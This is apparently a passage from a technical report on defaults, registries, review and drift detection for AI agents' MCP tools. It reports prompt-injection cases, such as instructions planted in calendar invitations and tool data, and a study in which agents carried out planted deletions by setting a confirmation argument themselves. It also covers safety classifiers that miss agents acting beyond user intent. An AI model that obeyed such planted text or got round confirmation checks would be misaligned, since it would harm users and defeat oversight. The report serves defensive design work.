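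Tools that only read data can also cause large losses. If `export_tickets` could leak the whole complaint history at a loss of $200,000, the expected loss from allowing it would be $400 at the same p. The default should depend on the size of the possible loss, and whether a tool reads or writes is only a rough guide to that size.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in use that decides whether an agent needs permission to write a file based on the file's location. The system gives coding agents to scientists who run large computing workflows. An agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without a prompt, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. The designers added this restriction because an agent could otherwise edit its own configuration to change its own permissions. In the standard setting, submitting a workflow always requires confirmation,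 even for users who have switched off prompts for routine shell commands.

### Who decides that a tool only reads

A default that treats read-only tools differently needs a label on every tool, and under MCP the server's developer supplies it. Since March 2025, the protocol has had four optional yes-or-no labels, called annotations. `readOnlyHint` means that a tool doesn't modify its environment, and `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside systems. If a label is missing, the protocol assumes the riskier value, so a tool with no labels is treated as one that modifies its environment, may destroy something, can't safely be repeated and deals with outside systems.

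Many tools have no annotations, but the share varies widely between studies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) checked 98,291 tools on the reachable remote servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26 per cent had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found none on 59 per cent of 2,766 tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found none on 82 per cent of 1,856 tools. One likely reason for the spread is that servers annotate all their tools or none. In the random sample, 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A single publisher with many tools can therefore change the overall share substantially, and the first study did have one dominant publisher.

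Labels are also less informative than their number suggests. In the census, 66 per cent of tools had a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of them were also marked read-only, which makes that label meaningless. Only 13 per cent had a destructive or non-destructive label that applied, and 3 per cent were marked destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports a higher share from source code, where two coders listed 1,519 tools in 40 repositories and judged 319 (21 per cent) destructive. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that suppliers under-report destructive tools.

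Destructive tools are hard to detect automatically. The automatic extractor in the same study flagged only 54 of those 319 destructive tools. It missed 131 entirely, often because a framework generated the tool definitions at runtime, and found the other 134 but didn't classify them as destructive. People also disagree about borderline cases. In a separate check of 60 tools, the annotators disagreed about five, all of them actions that were reversible or did little harm, such as renaming a project.

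A supplier may also lie about its tools. The Model Context Protocol specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A malicious supplier would label its tool read-only so that a lenient default lets it run. For such a tool, p would be higher than 0.002. If it were 0.2, allowing the tool would cost $10,000 on the figures above. Allowing reading tools and denying writing ones saves the shop $200 a week compared with denying everything, so one malicious tool would cancel out almost a year of savings. A sensible rule is to let an unknown supplier's labels make the default stricter but never looser. The shop can believe a destructive label, since a supplier gains little by lying about that. A read-only label should count only once the shop has another reason to trust the server, such as the review described in the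 next section.

Google Cloud's permission system comes close to this. *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that blocks every MCP tool without a read-only label, for every user, across a project, folder or whole organisation. The rule treats a missing `tool.isReadOnly` attribute as false, so the client gets an error if it calls an unlabelled tool. Google Cloud supports the attribute only in deny rules, so a read-only label can exempt a tool from this block, but administrators can't use it to grant access. If a tool is wrongly labelled read-only, the rule won't block it, and an agent that already holds a grant covering the tool can use it.

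A coding agent's own built-in tools are easier to handle. Claude Code's auto mode has a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, and it runs them without further checks. Anthropic wrote both the tools and the list, so it doesn't have to rely on an outside supplier's claims about what a tool does.

### What current products do with new tools

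In Anthropic's hosted agents, built-in tools, including the shell, run automatically by default, while tools from MCP servers wait for approval. Anthropic says a tool that a supplier adds to a server should not run in the developer's application without approval. A developer can change the default for a whole server, but setting it to "always allow" also covers every tool the server gains later. Changes to the settings apply only to sessions that start afterwards, so tightening a policy doesn't affect an agent that is already running.

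With the "auto" setting, the service assesses each call separately, based on the tool, its arguments, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It runs calls it judges safe, refuses those it judges high-risk, and asks when it can't tell. The developer's application can't override a refusal. Hosted toolsets use this setting only if the developer selects it.

The shop would have to be careful with "auto", because when an application posts text as a user message, the service treats that text as the user's wishes. If the shop forwarded customers' tickets as user messages, a customer's words could help get a refund approved. Anthropic recommends "always ask" for any tool that the operator wouldn't let such a customer run without review.

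These settings don't apply to custom tools, which run in the developer's own application. When the agent requests one, the developer's code has to decide whether to run it. If the shop wrote its own `refund_payment` function instead of using the payment service's connector, Anthropic's permission policy would not affect refunds.

Claude Code, by contrast, has started new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps on those plans and notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

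In auto mode, a call to an outside tool that no rule mentions goes to a classifier model for review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results, which might contain planted instructions, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a wrong decision. A fast check flags doubtful calls, and a slower check then uses reasoning to review them. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

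Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It did better on the 1,053 commands from the later study, blocking 937. Anthropic describes the classifier as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check each action carefully.

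For an unlisted tool, a classifier can be a better default than a tired reviewer. It doesn't increase the policy's coverage, because it evaluates one call at a time and nobody at the company has decided what the tool is for. It also can't apply the company's business rules unless someone writes them down for it.

According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, ChatGPT workspace administrators can choose whether to enable all new actions in an app, enable only those that read, or disable them. New apps themselves generally start out disabled in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and enabled in Business workspaces.

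OpenAI recently moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the existing Google Drive app. Business workspaces had the actions from the start, but Enterprise and Edu workspaces couldn't use them until an administrator switched them on. A small company on the Business plan therefore got the more permissive default, even though it probably has fewer people to review such changes.

A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks before it uses an enabled action. ChatGPT can always ask, ask only before changes, or approve whatever OpenAI considers low-risk. Some apps also offer a setting that allows all actions. If the shop made two cautious-looking choices, enabling only new read actions and letting ChatGPT read without asking, a tool like `export_tickets` could become available and run without a prompt if it counted as a read.

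These controls also have gaps. Disabling new actions leaves existing ones enabled, including any that an administrator never examined. Some apps have no controls for individual actions, so an administrator can only manage access to the app as a whole. The approval settings apply to ChatGPT conversations, but Workspace Agents, which members build for particular jobs, follow the settings their builder chose.

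**Microsoft Power Platform.** Microsoft has been trying to replace a permissive default with a strict one. Its older data policies sort connectors into Business, Non-Business and Blocked groups, and put each new connector in the group the administrator has set as the default. They also couldn't block certain core connectors, such as the one for the document system SharePoint. The replacement, called advanced connector policies, is an allowlist that covers connectors, their individual actions and MCP servers. Anything an administrator hasn't added stays blocked, including new connectors.

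It is unclear whether the policies are currently available. Microsoft first planned to release them in August 2025, then moved the date to 30 November. In June 2026 it announced that they were generally available. But an undated copy of Microsoft's notice on the website of itelio, an IT services firm, gives 4 June as the release date and opens with an update that Microsoft had disabled the feature and would announce a new date. Nakhaei (2026), in *ACP, Agents and the Move Toward Capability-Level Governance*, wrote about the policies in October as if they were in use but did not address their availability, which is weak evidence of a second release. Administrators should check that the option works in their own account before relying on it.

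Even where the allowlist works, it is off until an administrator turns it on, and it applies only to connectors that Microsoft has certified. The older policies still govern custom connectors, which a company builds for its own systems, and connectors that make arbitrary web requests. Microsoft also rules out ever covering "virtual connectors", which switch features such as parts of its agent builder on or off and don't link to outside services. A company that adopted the strict new policy and dropped the older ones could lose control of its custom connectors. Most changes to data policies take effect within an hour, but a large organisation may wait up to 24 hours.

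### The case for deny lists

Advice from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) seems to contradict this caution. AWS customers can set service control policies, which are rules that apply across many accounts in an organisation. Each account starts with a policy named `FullAWSAccess`, which permits everything, and the customer then adds rules to deny particular actions. AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends explicit denials for most of these policies, rather than removing `FullAWSAccess` and listing what the organisation permits.

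One argument for a deny list is that it needs less upkeep. AWS's *Codify your best practices using service control policies* points out that the customer needn't edit a deny list when AWS launches a service. With an allowlist, every level of the organisation, from the top down to the account, has to permit the new service before anyone can use it. A mistake with an allowlist can also block every service, as happens when someone removes `FullAWSAccess` without replacing it. Deny lists usually take less space too, which matters because AWS limits the size of a policy.

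The other argument for an explicit denial is that a later rule can't accidentally override it. Suppose the shop keeps its agent away from `delete_customer` by not allowing it. If a colleague later allows the whole customer database connector for a different reason, the agent gains access to `delete_customer` even though nobody removed a rule. An explicit denial would still block it, because in AWS, as in Claude Code, a denial overrides any permission. AWS gives overlapping permissions as the reason for its recommendation.

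The advice is safe in AWS because service control policies don't grant anything. They set the most that anyone may receive, and a separate set of rules inside each account grants permissions to particular users and programs. Those inner rules deny by default. If L is the set of actions within the outer limit, G the set that the inner rules grant and D the set that any rule explicitly denies, the permitted actions are

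(L ∩ G) \ D

meaning everything that is in both L and G but not in D. When AWS launches a new service, a broad L includes it immediately, but G doesn't, so nobody can use it until somebody grants it. The organisation as a whole therefore denies by default, even though its outer policy allows by default. There are exceptions: service control policies don't affect the account that manages the organisation or the special roles that AWS services use, and an account's root user isn't subject to the inner default of deny.

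A company with several agents could copy this arrangement. Its security team would list the few things no agent may do, such as deleting customer records or changing its own permissions. Each agent's owners would grant it the tools it needs, and the default for everything else would be deny or ask. When the ticketing supplier releases `export_tickets`, the security team's list doesn't mention it and no agent has a grant for it, so the default applies without anyone having to update the list or the grants.

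A deny list can become incomplete even if it needs little upkeep. A rule that forbids `delete_customer` doesn't match a new tool called `purge_customers`, although both do the same thing. Because the old rule still works as written, nobody feels a need to update it. Rules that describe a property cover new tools better than rules that list names. An example policy from AWS denies requests outside its Frankfurt region, apart from a list of exempt actions, so it also covers services launched after the rule was written. Google Cloud's rule against tools without a read-only label works the same way. Both rules depend on a property that the platform can check, but a tool's label may be wrong, whereas AWS can tell which region a request is for.

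The inner grants are the weaker part of the arrangement. If the shop uses a wildcard to grant the whole ticketing connector, as cloud customers often do with their own services, `export_tickets` is in G from the start. The broad outer limit also allows it, so the default of deny never applies.

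## Reviewing tools before agents may call them

A default of deny or ask only holds back a new tool until somebody decides what to do with it, and a wildcard grant that covers the tool lets agents call it immediately. A registration gate prevents agents from calling a tool until someone has reviewed it and written a rule for it.

Approving a server should not mean approving every tool it offers. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) wanted an agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting them in the usual way would have given the model every tool the servers advertised, including any that deleted mail. Metere's software instead admits each server with a closed list of permitted tools. If the model calls any other tool, the host blocks the call before contacting Google, even if the server advertises that tool.

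### From request to rule

The review starts with a request that states a purpose and names an owner. In Microsoft's internal review, the owner declares what the server does, which data it touches, how callers authenticate, where it runs and who is on call for it. Wang explains in *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) that Pinterest requires an owning team for every server except one-off experiments.

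The reviewers then record the tool's source and exact version. If the company runs the package itself, they can limit the approval to that version. A supplier can change a remote server at any time, so the reviewers can only save its tool definitions and examine the supplier more closely. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends a stricter review for remote servers, covering authentication, data handling and network exposure.

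The next step is to review credentials, because a narrowly scoped token limits the damage from later mistakes. Microsoft expects tokens to be short-lived and to carry only the permissions the work needs. Its *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* adds that administrators should grant those permissions to each agent separately.

After settling the credential, the reviewers classify each operation. *When Neither Side Confirms* calls a tool destructive, the most dangerous class, if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. One dangerous argument is enough, even if most calls are harmless. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), Amazon's internal registry labels servers by nearly the same three properties as the Agents Rule of Two, and Amazon then scans agent configurations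 for dangerous combinations.

Test calls show whether the declarations are true. Microsoft's reviewers connect as a client would, compare the tool descriptions with what the owner declared, probe for planted instructions and check that destructive actions trigger a prompt. They should run that last check on the host the agent will use. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes a database server that has the host ask the user before it drops a database, but drops it without asking if the host can't relay the question. If the reviewer's host can relay the question and the agent's can't, the reviewer will see a confirmation that the agent's users never get. The study estimates that 90 per cent of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, and 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and developer toolkits it examined have no approval step by default.

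Finally, the reviewers write a rule for each tool, set an expiry date and publish the entry. AWS suggests recording the tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. A company would probably want to record the owner and the rule too. AWS recommends that software remove expired tools automatically, so an approval ends even if everyone forgets about it.

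### Enforcing the registry when a call is made

AWS lists four common mistakes. Companies let agents discover and call any available tool without review. They keep the registry as a static document, which agents can bypass. They assess remote servers as if they were local. And they don't pin versions, so agents pick up unreviewed releases.

Keeping the registry as a document is perhaps the easiest of these to miss, since a spreadsheet of approved tools can be accurate and up to date while an agent calls a tool that isn't on it. Buying a gateway, a service through which agents reach their tools, doesn't necessarily fix this. AWS warns that its gateway doesn't deny calls by default, so any agent that can reach it can call any service an administrator has added. AWS's remedy is a separate set of default-deny rules.

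Microsoft calls this layer a control plane, meaning software that decides whether a call may run before the server receives it. Its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit sits between the MCP client and the servers. It scans tool definitions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, then checks every call against written rules that allow it, deny it or require approval. It also inspects the server's response and logs the decision. To support the case for the toolkit, Microsoft cites an internal test in which models had only safety instructions in their prompts, and more than a quarter of the 45 adversarial prompts led to a policy violation. As of April 2026, the toolkit checked calls one at a time and could not detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls. Microsoft also said the toolkit only partly covered the risk from unregistered servers.

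Those servers tend to be on developers' own computers. A company can publish a registry of MCP servers for the code editor VS Code, but GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) explains that by default the registry only makes recommendations and developers can use any server. The "Registry only" setting blocks servers that aren't listed. At that time GitHub checked local servers by name alone, so a developer could edit the configuration behind an approved name. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers. AWS describes a similar registry that clients typically fetch again every 24 hours, so a withdrawn server could stay in use until the next day.

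A registry's own settings can also let in unreviewed tools. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* describes an "Allow all tools" option for an approved server, which covers any tool the supplier adds later. Administrators can instead write name patterns such as `^get_.*`, which permits every tool whose name starts with "get_". JFrog presents these patterns as protection against minor updates, but the supplier chooses the names, so a new tool with a matching name is permitted without review.

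### A calendar connector, reviewed in full

Suppose the shop wants its support agent to book phone calls with customers. The calendar supplier hosts an MCP server with three tools: `list_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. The head of support makes the request and becomes the owner. Because the server is remote, the reviewers save the three definitions and note the server's address and the date.

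The connector's standard sign-in would give the agent access to every calendar the head of support can open, including the directors'. The reviewers therefore create a separate account that can open only one call-back calendar, and connect the agent through that account. They then make test calls with invented customers.

`list_events` returns the call-back calendar and gives an error when the reviewers try a director's calendar. It doesn't change anything, but it returns customers' names and phone numbers. It also returns text from strangers, since anyone who knows the calendar's address can send it an invitation with instructions for the agent in the title. The reviewers therefore mark the tool as a source of both private data and untrusted content.

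If an agent fills in the optional `attendees` argument of `create_event`, the calendar provider immediately emails an invitation, with the full event description, to every address listed. An agent that follows instructions in a malicious invitation could send a customer's record to anyone this way. Although `create_event` looks like a plain writing tool, it counts as destructive under the definition above because it sends messages.

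`delete_event` removes one appointment if the call includes a date. Without a date, it removes the entire recurring series and emails a cancellation to everyone invited. The tool has a `confirm` argument, but the model can fill that in itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* tested this kind of safeguard by planting an instruction in the data an agent read, telling it to delete a second note. When the planted text didn't mention the confirmation argument, models attempted the deletion 169 times and completed 127 of those attempts by setting the argument themselves.

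The review ends in three rules, written here in Claude Code's format:

| Rule | Decision | Reason | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mcp__calendar__list_events` | allow | the account can read only one calendar | after 12 months |
| `mcp__calendar__create_event` | ask | invitations can carry customer data to any address | after 6 months |
| `mcp__calendar__delete_event` | deny | one incomplete call can cancel a whole series | never |

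The policy explicitly denies `delete_event` so that a later grant of the whole connector can't override the denial. When a customer wants to cancel a call, the agent has to pass the request to a person, which the head of support accepts because cancellations are rare. The prompts for `create_event` will be more of a nuisance. The shop could reduce them with a small program that compares the `attendees` with the customer's address on the ticket and prompts only when they differ.

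Before publishing the entry, the reviewers have the agent request all three tools from an ordinary session. The lookup runs, the booking waits for approval and the deletion fails. This tests the registry and the host together, which reading the rule file would not do.

### How well automated vetting works

A review like this might take an experienced person half a day, which is a reason to automate it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an auditor that lists what a server can do. Its static analysis searches Python source code and tool descriptions for patterns that indicate a capability, such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic analysis starts the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile arguments, while a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the resulting commands, file accesses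 and network connections. The auditor adds up the capabilities it finds to give a weighted risk score out of 100 and recommends protections, such as read-only access to folders.

Huang and colleagues tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis caught both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it doesn't yet support. Dynamic analysis caught all nine because it observes how a server behaves, regardless of programming language.

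The test covered only nine servers, and because none was harmless, it doesn't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The score may well reflect what any JavaScript server does when it starts up.

It also matters which risk level blocks a release. Huang and colleagues suggest stopping a software release if the auditor rates it "critical", but neither analysis rated any of the nine vulnerable servers that high, so a gate with that setting would have admitted all of them.

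Other scanners try to decide whether a tool or skill is malicious. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, with and without a language model. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran several scanners on skills from sources excluded from its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran another Cisco scanner on the tool definitions from sessions with tampered MCP servers.

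| Scanner | Test material | Malicious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, tuned alarm threshold | 140 skills | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a language model | the same 140 skills | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco, fixed settings | skills from separate sources | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | skills from separate sources | 25% | 50% |
| Cisco, tool definitions only | 1,871 MCP sessions | 16% | 16% |

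The scanners either missed most of the malicious cases or flagged more than half of the harmless ones, and SkillFortify did badly on both counts. Adding a language model made the Cisco skill scanner worse. The scanner that read only tool definitions couldn't detect changes to the code behind them. It flagged malicious and harmless sessions at the same rate, so its alerts didn't help tell them apart.

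Several scanners can disagree about a tool, and all of them can miss a problem. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skill listings and found that they disagreed on 38 per cent. It estimates that 24 per cent of the listings that none of them flagged should have been flagged.

Software does better with narrow questions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked a scanner's findings by hand and found that 79 to 93 per cent were correct for simple patterns, such as a missing version number, but only 17 to 24 per cent were correct where the answer depended on how the program later used a value. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) addressed this by tracing how outside input reaches a dangerous function and then running the server to confirm the flaw. It raised no false alarms on its harmless servers, but it missed types of flaw it doesn't model, such as SQL injection. A gate can therefore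 rely on software to check version numbers and record behaviour, but a "safe" result from a scanner is not a reason to approve a tool.

### ToolGuardian: separating facts from rules

Many scanners gather evidence and judge it in one step, so a reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can't tell which part was wrong. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) separates the two. It collects evidence from the tool's description, the system calls it makes, trial runs against imitation services and its source code. Software turns this evidence into short statements of fact, such as `capability(T, network_access)` for a tool T that can use the network. If T contacts a server that its description doesn't mention, the software also records `effect_mismatch(T, undeclared_network_access)`.

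The policy is a list of declarative rules, which state when a decision follows and leave the working-out to a solver. One of their examples is

```
deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).
```

Under one rule, the gate denies any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. Like other rules that describe a property, it also covers new tools, as long as someone has established what they can do. The rules can reject a tool, admit it fully, or admit it with a warning or restrictions.

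Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They had made the malicious tools by adding harmful code to real open-source tools and leaving the descriptions alone. They also gave the same facts to a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with written policy instructions. The table shows how many tools each rejected, out of eight:

| Evidence available | Malicious, by rules | Harmless, by rules | Malicious, by model | Harmless, by model |
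|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding system calls | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding trial runs | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Adding source code | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

When the evidence included trial runs, the model did as well as the rules. With less evidence, it issued warnings where the rules rejected. An ordinary program with hand-written risk scores also tied when trial runs were included, so the quality of the evidence mattered more than the method of judging it. One advantage of the rules is that a reviewer can read why they rejected a tool and get the same answer next time.

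With access to source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One of the harmless tools was a terminal controller, which runs programs and captures the screen because its users want it to. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the level of evidence. The system therefore separates tools to reject from tools to restrict, and someone at the company still has to work out the restrictions, as the shop did for its calendar.

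In a separate test, the rules, the scoring program and the model each produced the correct decision on all 20 tasks. Ravindran and Deochake designed the tasks alongside the rules, so they take this as evidence that the software follows the specification. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's instructions but kept the same facts, the model got five of the 20 wrong.

Ravindran and Deochake describe their rules as an executable specification, "not as a proof that the policy is complete". The solver always reaches the same decision from the same facts, but a rule can be wrong, an exception can be missing, and a trial run can fail to trigger the harmful code. A test of 16 tools and 20 tasks can't rule out such errors for the thousands of tools it didn't include. They recommend formal checks of the most important properties and independently written tests.

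### Queues and unapproved tools

A review that takes too long may make things less safe, because people who can't wait will connect tools without telling anyone. The shop already receives six tools a week and reviews four. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). Of these, 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight when no approved option existed, and 51 per cent had connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI risks rise*). Staff interviewed at critical infrastructure organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) also cited a shortage of approved tools. These sources mostly concern whole AI applications, but nothing suggests people would be more patient about connectors.

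DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, summarises 2019 findings that approval by people outside the team, such as an approval board, slowed software releases, with no sign that it reduced failures. Slow approval led teams to release larger batches of changes, which are riskier. DORA recommends review by colleagues together with automated tests. These findings apply only partly to agent tools, because DORA studied changes written by a company's own developers, and colleagues know much less about an MCP server written by a stranger.

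**Review tiers** focus effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Uber checks outside MCP servers more strictly than internal ones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. Microsoft's approval guidance calls for a vendor risk assessment for third-party servers and a code review for custom ones, while servers from Microsoft's own catalogue have already passed its tests.

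Suppose that four of the shop's six new tools each week only read data, the other two write, and a quick review takes a quarter as long as a full one. Four quick reviews and two full ones would take as long as three full reviews, so the staff could keep up and have a quarter of their time left for the backlog. A read-only label isn't enough to qualify a tool for quick review, since `export_tickets` would still need a full one.

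**Shared approvals** avoid repeated work. Docker maintains a catalogue of MCP servers that many companies use. Each night, software checks the original projects for new versions and proposes updates, and Docker reviews the new code before it enters the catalogue. Within a company, several agents can rely on one investigation of a tool's source, credentials and behaviour, but they shouldn't automatically share the resulting rule. A scheduling agent with no access to customer records could probably create events without asking, but the shop's support agent shouldn't.

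**Time limits** stop approvals from lasting longer than the reasons for them, but renewals also take reviewing time. If the shop did a quick renewal every year for each of the 216 tools it has by week 26, the renewals would take slightly more than the quarter of its time that the tiers had freed. Renewing only the 72 tools that write or administer would leave time for two or three more quick reviews a week, enough to clear a backlog of 52 reading tools in about 20 weeks. Short limits can also let people start sooner. For example, the shop could approve a tool for two weeks on a test account with invented data while the full review is pending.

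There is little evidence that these measures work. Microsoft says its reviews have become faster and unapproved servers have declined, but it gives no figures. It credits a standard review path and a better inventory, and it also sends anyone who connects an unapproved server a reminder with a way to register it. Pinterest's servers handled 66,000 calls a month from 844 people, so a gate is compatible with heavy use, but these figures don't show how many people bypassed it. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, has the closest evidence on tiers. It reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with software delivery performance, while requiring it for every change had a negative one.

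A company can check how well its review process is working by tracking how long requests wait for a decision and how many of the servers found by its inventory scans were never reviewed. If both numbers rise together, the wait is probably leading people to skip review, and the company should speed up low-risk reviews before adding more checks.

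## Detecting changes in tools already approved

An approval applies to a tool as it was when it was reviewed. For example, the shop's approval of `get_tracking` no longer fits because the carrier now passes customers' addresses to an analytics firm. The registration gate doesn't catch this change because the tool passed through it months ago. Catching drift, meaning changes after approval, requires further checks, and how much work they create depends on how often tools change.

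### How often servers and tools change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 88.6 days from the end of April 2026, while it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Bharti took 120 snapshots and computed a hash of every server's record in each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and it changes if any character in the text changes. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of the records had changed in some way, and 3.3 per cent had a new description.

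Projecting the daily rate forward gives a much higher figure. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of the records changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

This is three times what Bharti measured, because the same servers change repeatedly. Bharti counted 15,805 changes among 18,748 servers with enough observations, but only 4,652 of those servers changed at all. The 5 per cent of servers that changed most often made 61 per cent of the changes. A team that wants to know how many approvals have gone out of date needs the measured 11.9 per cent. The daily rate is still useful for estimating how many changes staff will have to review, since a server that changes five times may need five reviews.

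*Same Name, Different Server* compared published versions instead of dates. In August 2026, 8,900 of the registry's 21,643 servers had more than one version. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions. For 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or the destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of the silent changes were probably new wording, since 36.4 per cent of the servers had rewritten their descriptions, which the registry limits to 100 characters.

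More worrying, 370 servers (4.2 per cent) kept the same name but moved to a different host. An agent connected to such a server could start sending its requests to another machine without any notice from the protocol. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry's data.

The 51.1 per cent looks much worse than Bharti's 11.9 per cent partly because it covers up to eleven months and leaves out servers with a single version, which have had no chance to change. The same count is 21 per cent of all 21,643 servers.

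Neither study could detect changes in the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) obtained the definitions from the software packages, comparing 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools that a server originally offered and dropped another 22.1 per cent, so a review of the first version would have been out of date for more than half of the tools. These servers may be more actively developed than most, with an average of 18 versions each. The percentages cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

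### Pinning a tool to its approved definition

Pinning ties an approval to exactly what the reviewers examined, so a change voids it. The first step is to save each tool's full definition at approval and compute its hash. The definition should include the name, description, argument schema, output schema and annotations, because a change to any field left out of the hash goes unnoticed. For instance, ai-tool-guard's *MCP drift detection* hashes only the name and schema, so a supplier could add instructions for the model to a tool's description without changing the hash. mcpseal, a small open-source program, includes the description and stores the hashes in a file that a team can keep with its code.

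The software has to put each definition into a standard form before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order give a different hash. In Bharti's scanner, one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another didn't, which produced 34 false alarms among 781 apparent changes.

The team should also pin the code or server behind each tool definition. For a package the company runs itself, the team should pin the version number and a hash of the files, for both the package and the libraries it depends on. For a remote server, the team should pin at least the host address, so that a move to another host requires a new approval.

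From then on, the host or a gateway compares the hashes every time a server lists its tools. A check only at the start of a session would miss changes the server makes to its list while the agent is working. *Tool Definition Pinning*, the documentation for one MCP adapter, also notes that a new tool can appear after a session's original list has been reviewed. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole list, not just the tools the agent is about to call.

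If a tool's hash matches, its existing rule applies. If the tool is new, the default rule applies until someone reviews it. If a tool has disappeared, the team should retire its rule, or a later tool with the same name could inherit the approval. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server vanished from the registry and came back, and in 43 of them the record had changed.

If the hash doesn't match, the software suspends the tool. Suppose the calendar supplier adds an `attachments` argument to `create_event`. The shop's ask rule would still match the tool's name, but the staff wrote it with file-free invitations in mind. While the tool is suspended, the gateway should show a reviewer the old and new definitions side by side. It should also withhold the new definition from the model, since a description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

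Most mismatches will be harmless, and suspending a useful tool over a corrected typo is annoying. When the company runs the package itself, it can keep using the old version while someone reviews the new one. A remote server usually offers no old version, so the agent loses the tool until the review is done. Servers available only remotely made up 49.7 per cent of the MCP Registry in August 2026, up from 42.6 per cent in July, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*.

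Keeping an old version can be dangerous too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two releases of DBHub, a server for working with databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 ran a call that changed the database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. A company that had pinned the older release would have kept the flaw until it approved the newer one. Security fixes should therefore be reviewed before other updates.

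### Calls that wait while the server changes

An ask rule holds a tool call until someone approves it, and the server can change during the wait. Kim and Kang found a real example in GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A model that has read version 1.4's definition can correctly leave the argument out when creating a private repository. If an administrator returns to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the approved call creates a public repository.

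They also tested the delay with a hosted OpenAI model and an invented tool. While each call waited for permission, the server changed the meaning of a missing argument and sent a notice that its tools had changed. All 12 waiting calls ran with the new meaning, because the host had kept the model's original arguments and nothing triggered a review of them.

A second hash comparison just before execution would detect the change in the GitHub case, because the two versions have different definitions. The comparison should use the definition the model saw when it made the request, since version 1.3 may itself be approved. Requiring the model to set important arguments explicitly is an even simpler protection. When the request included `private: true`, both versions created a private repository.

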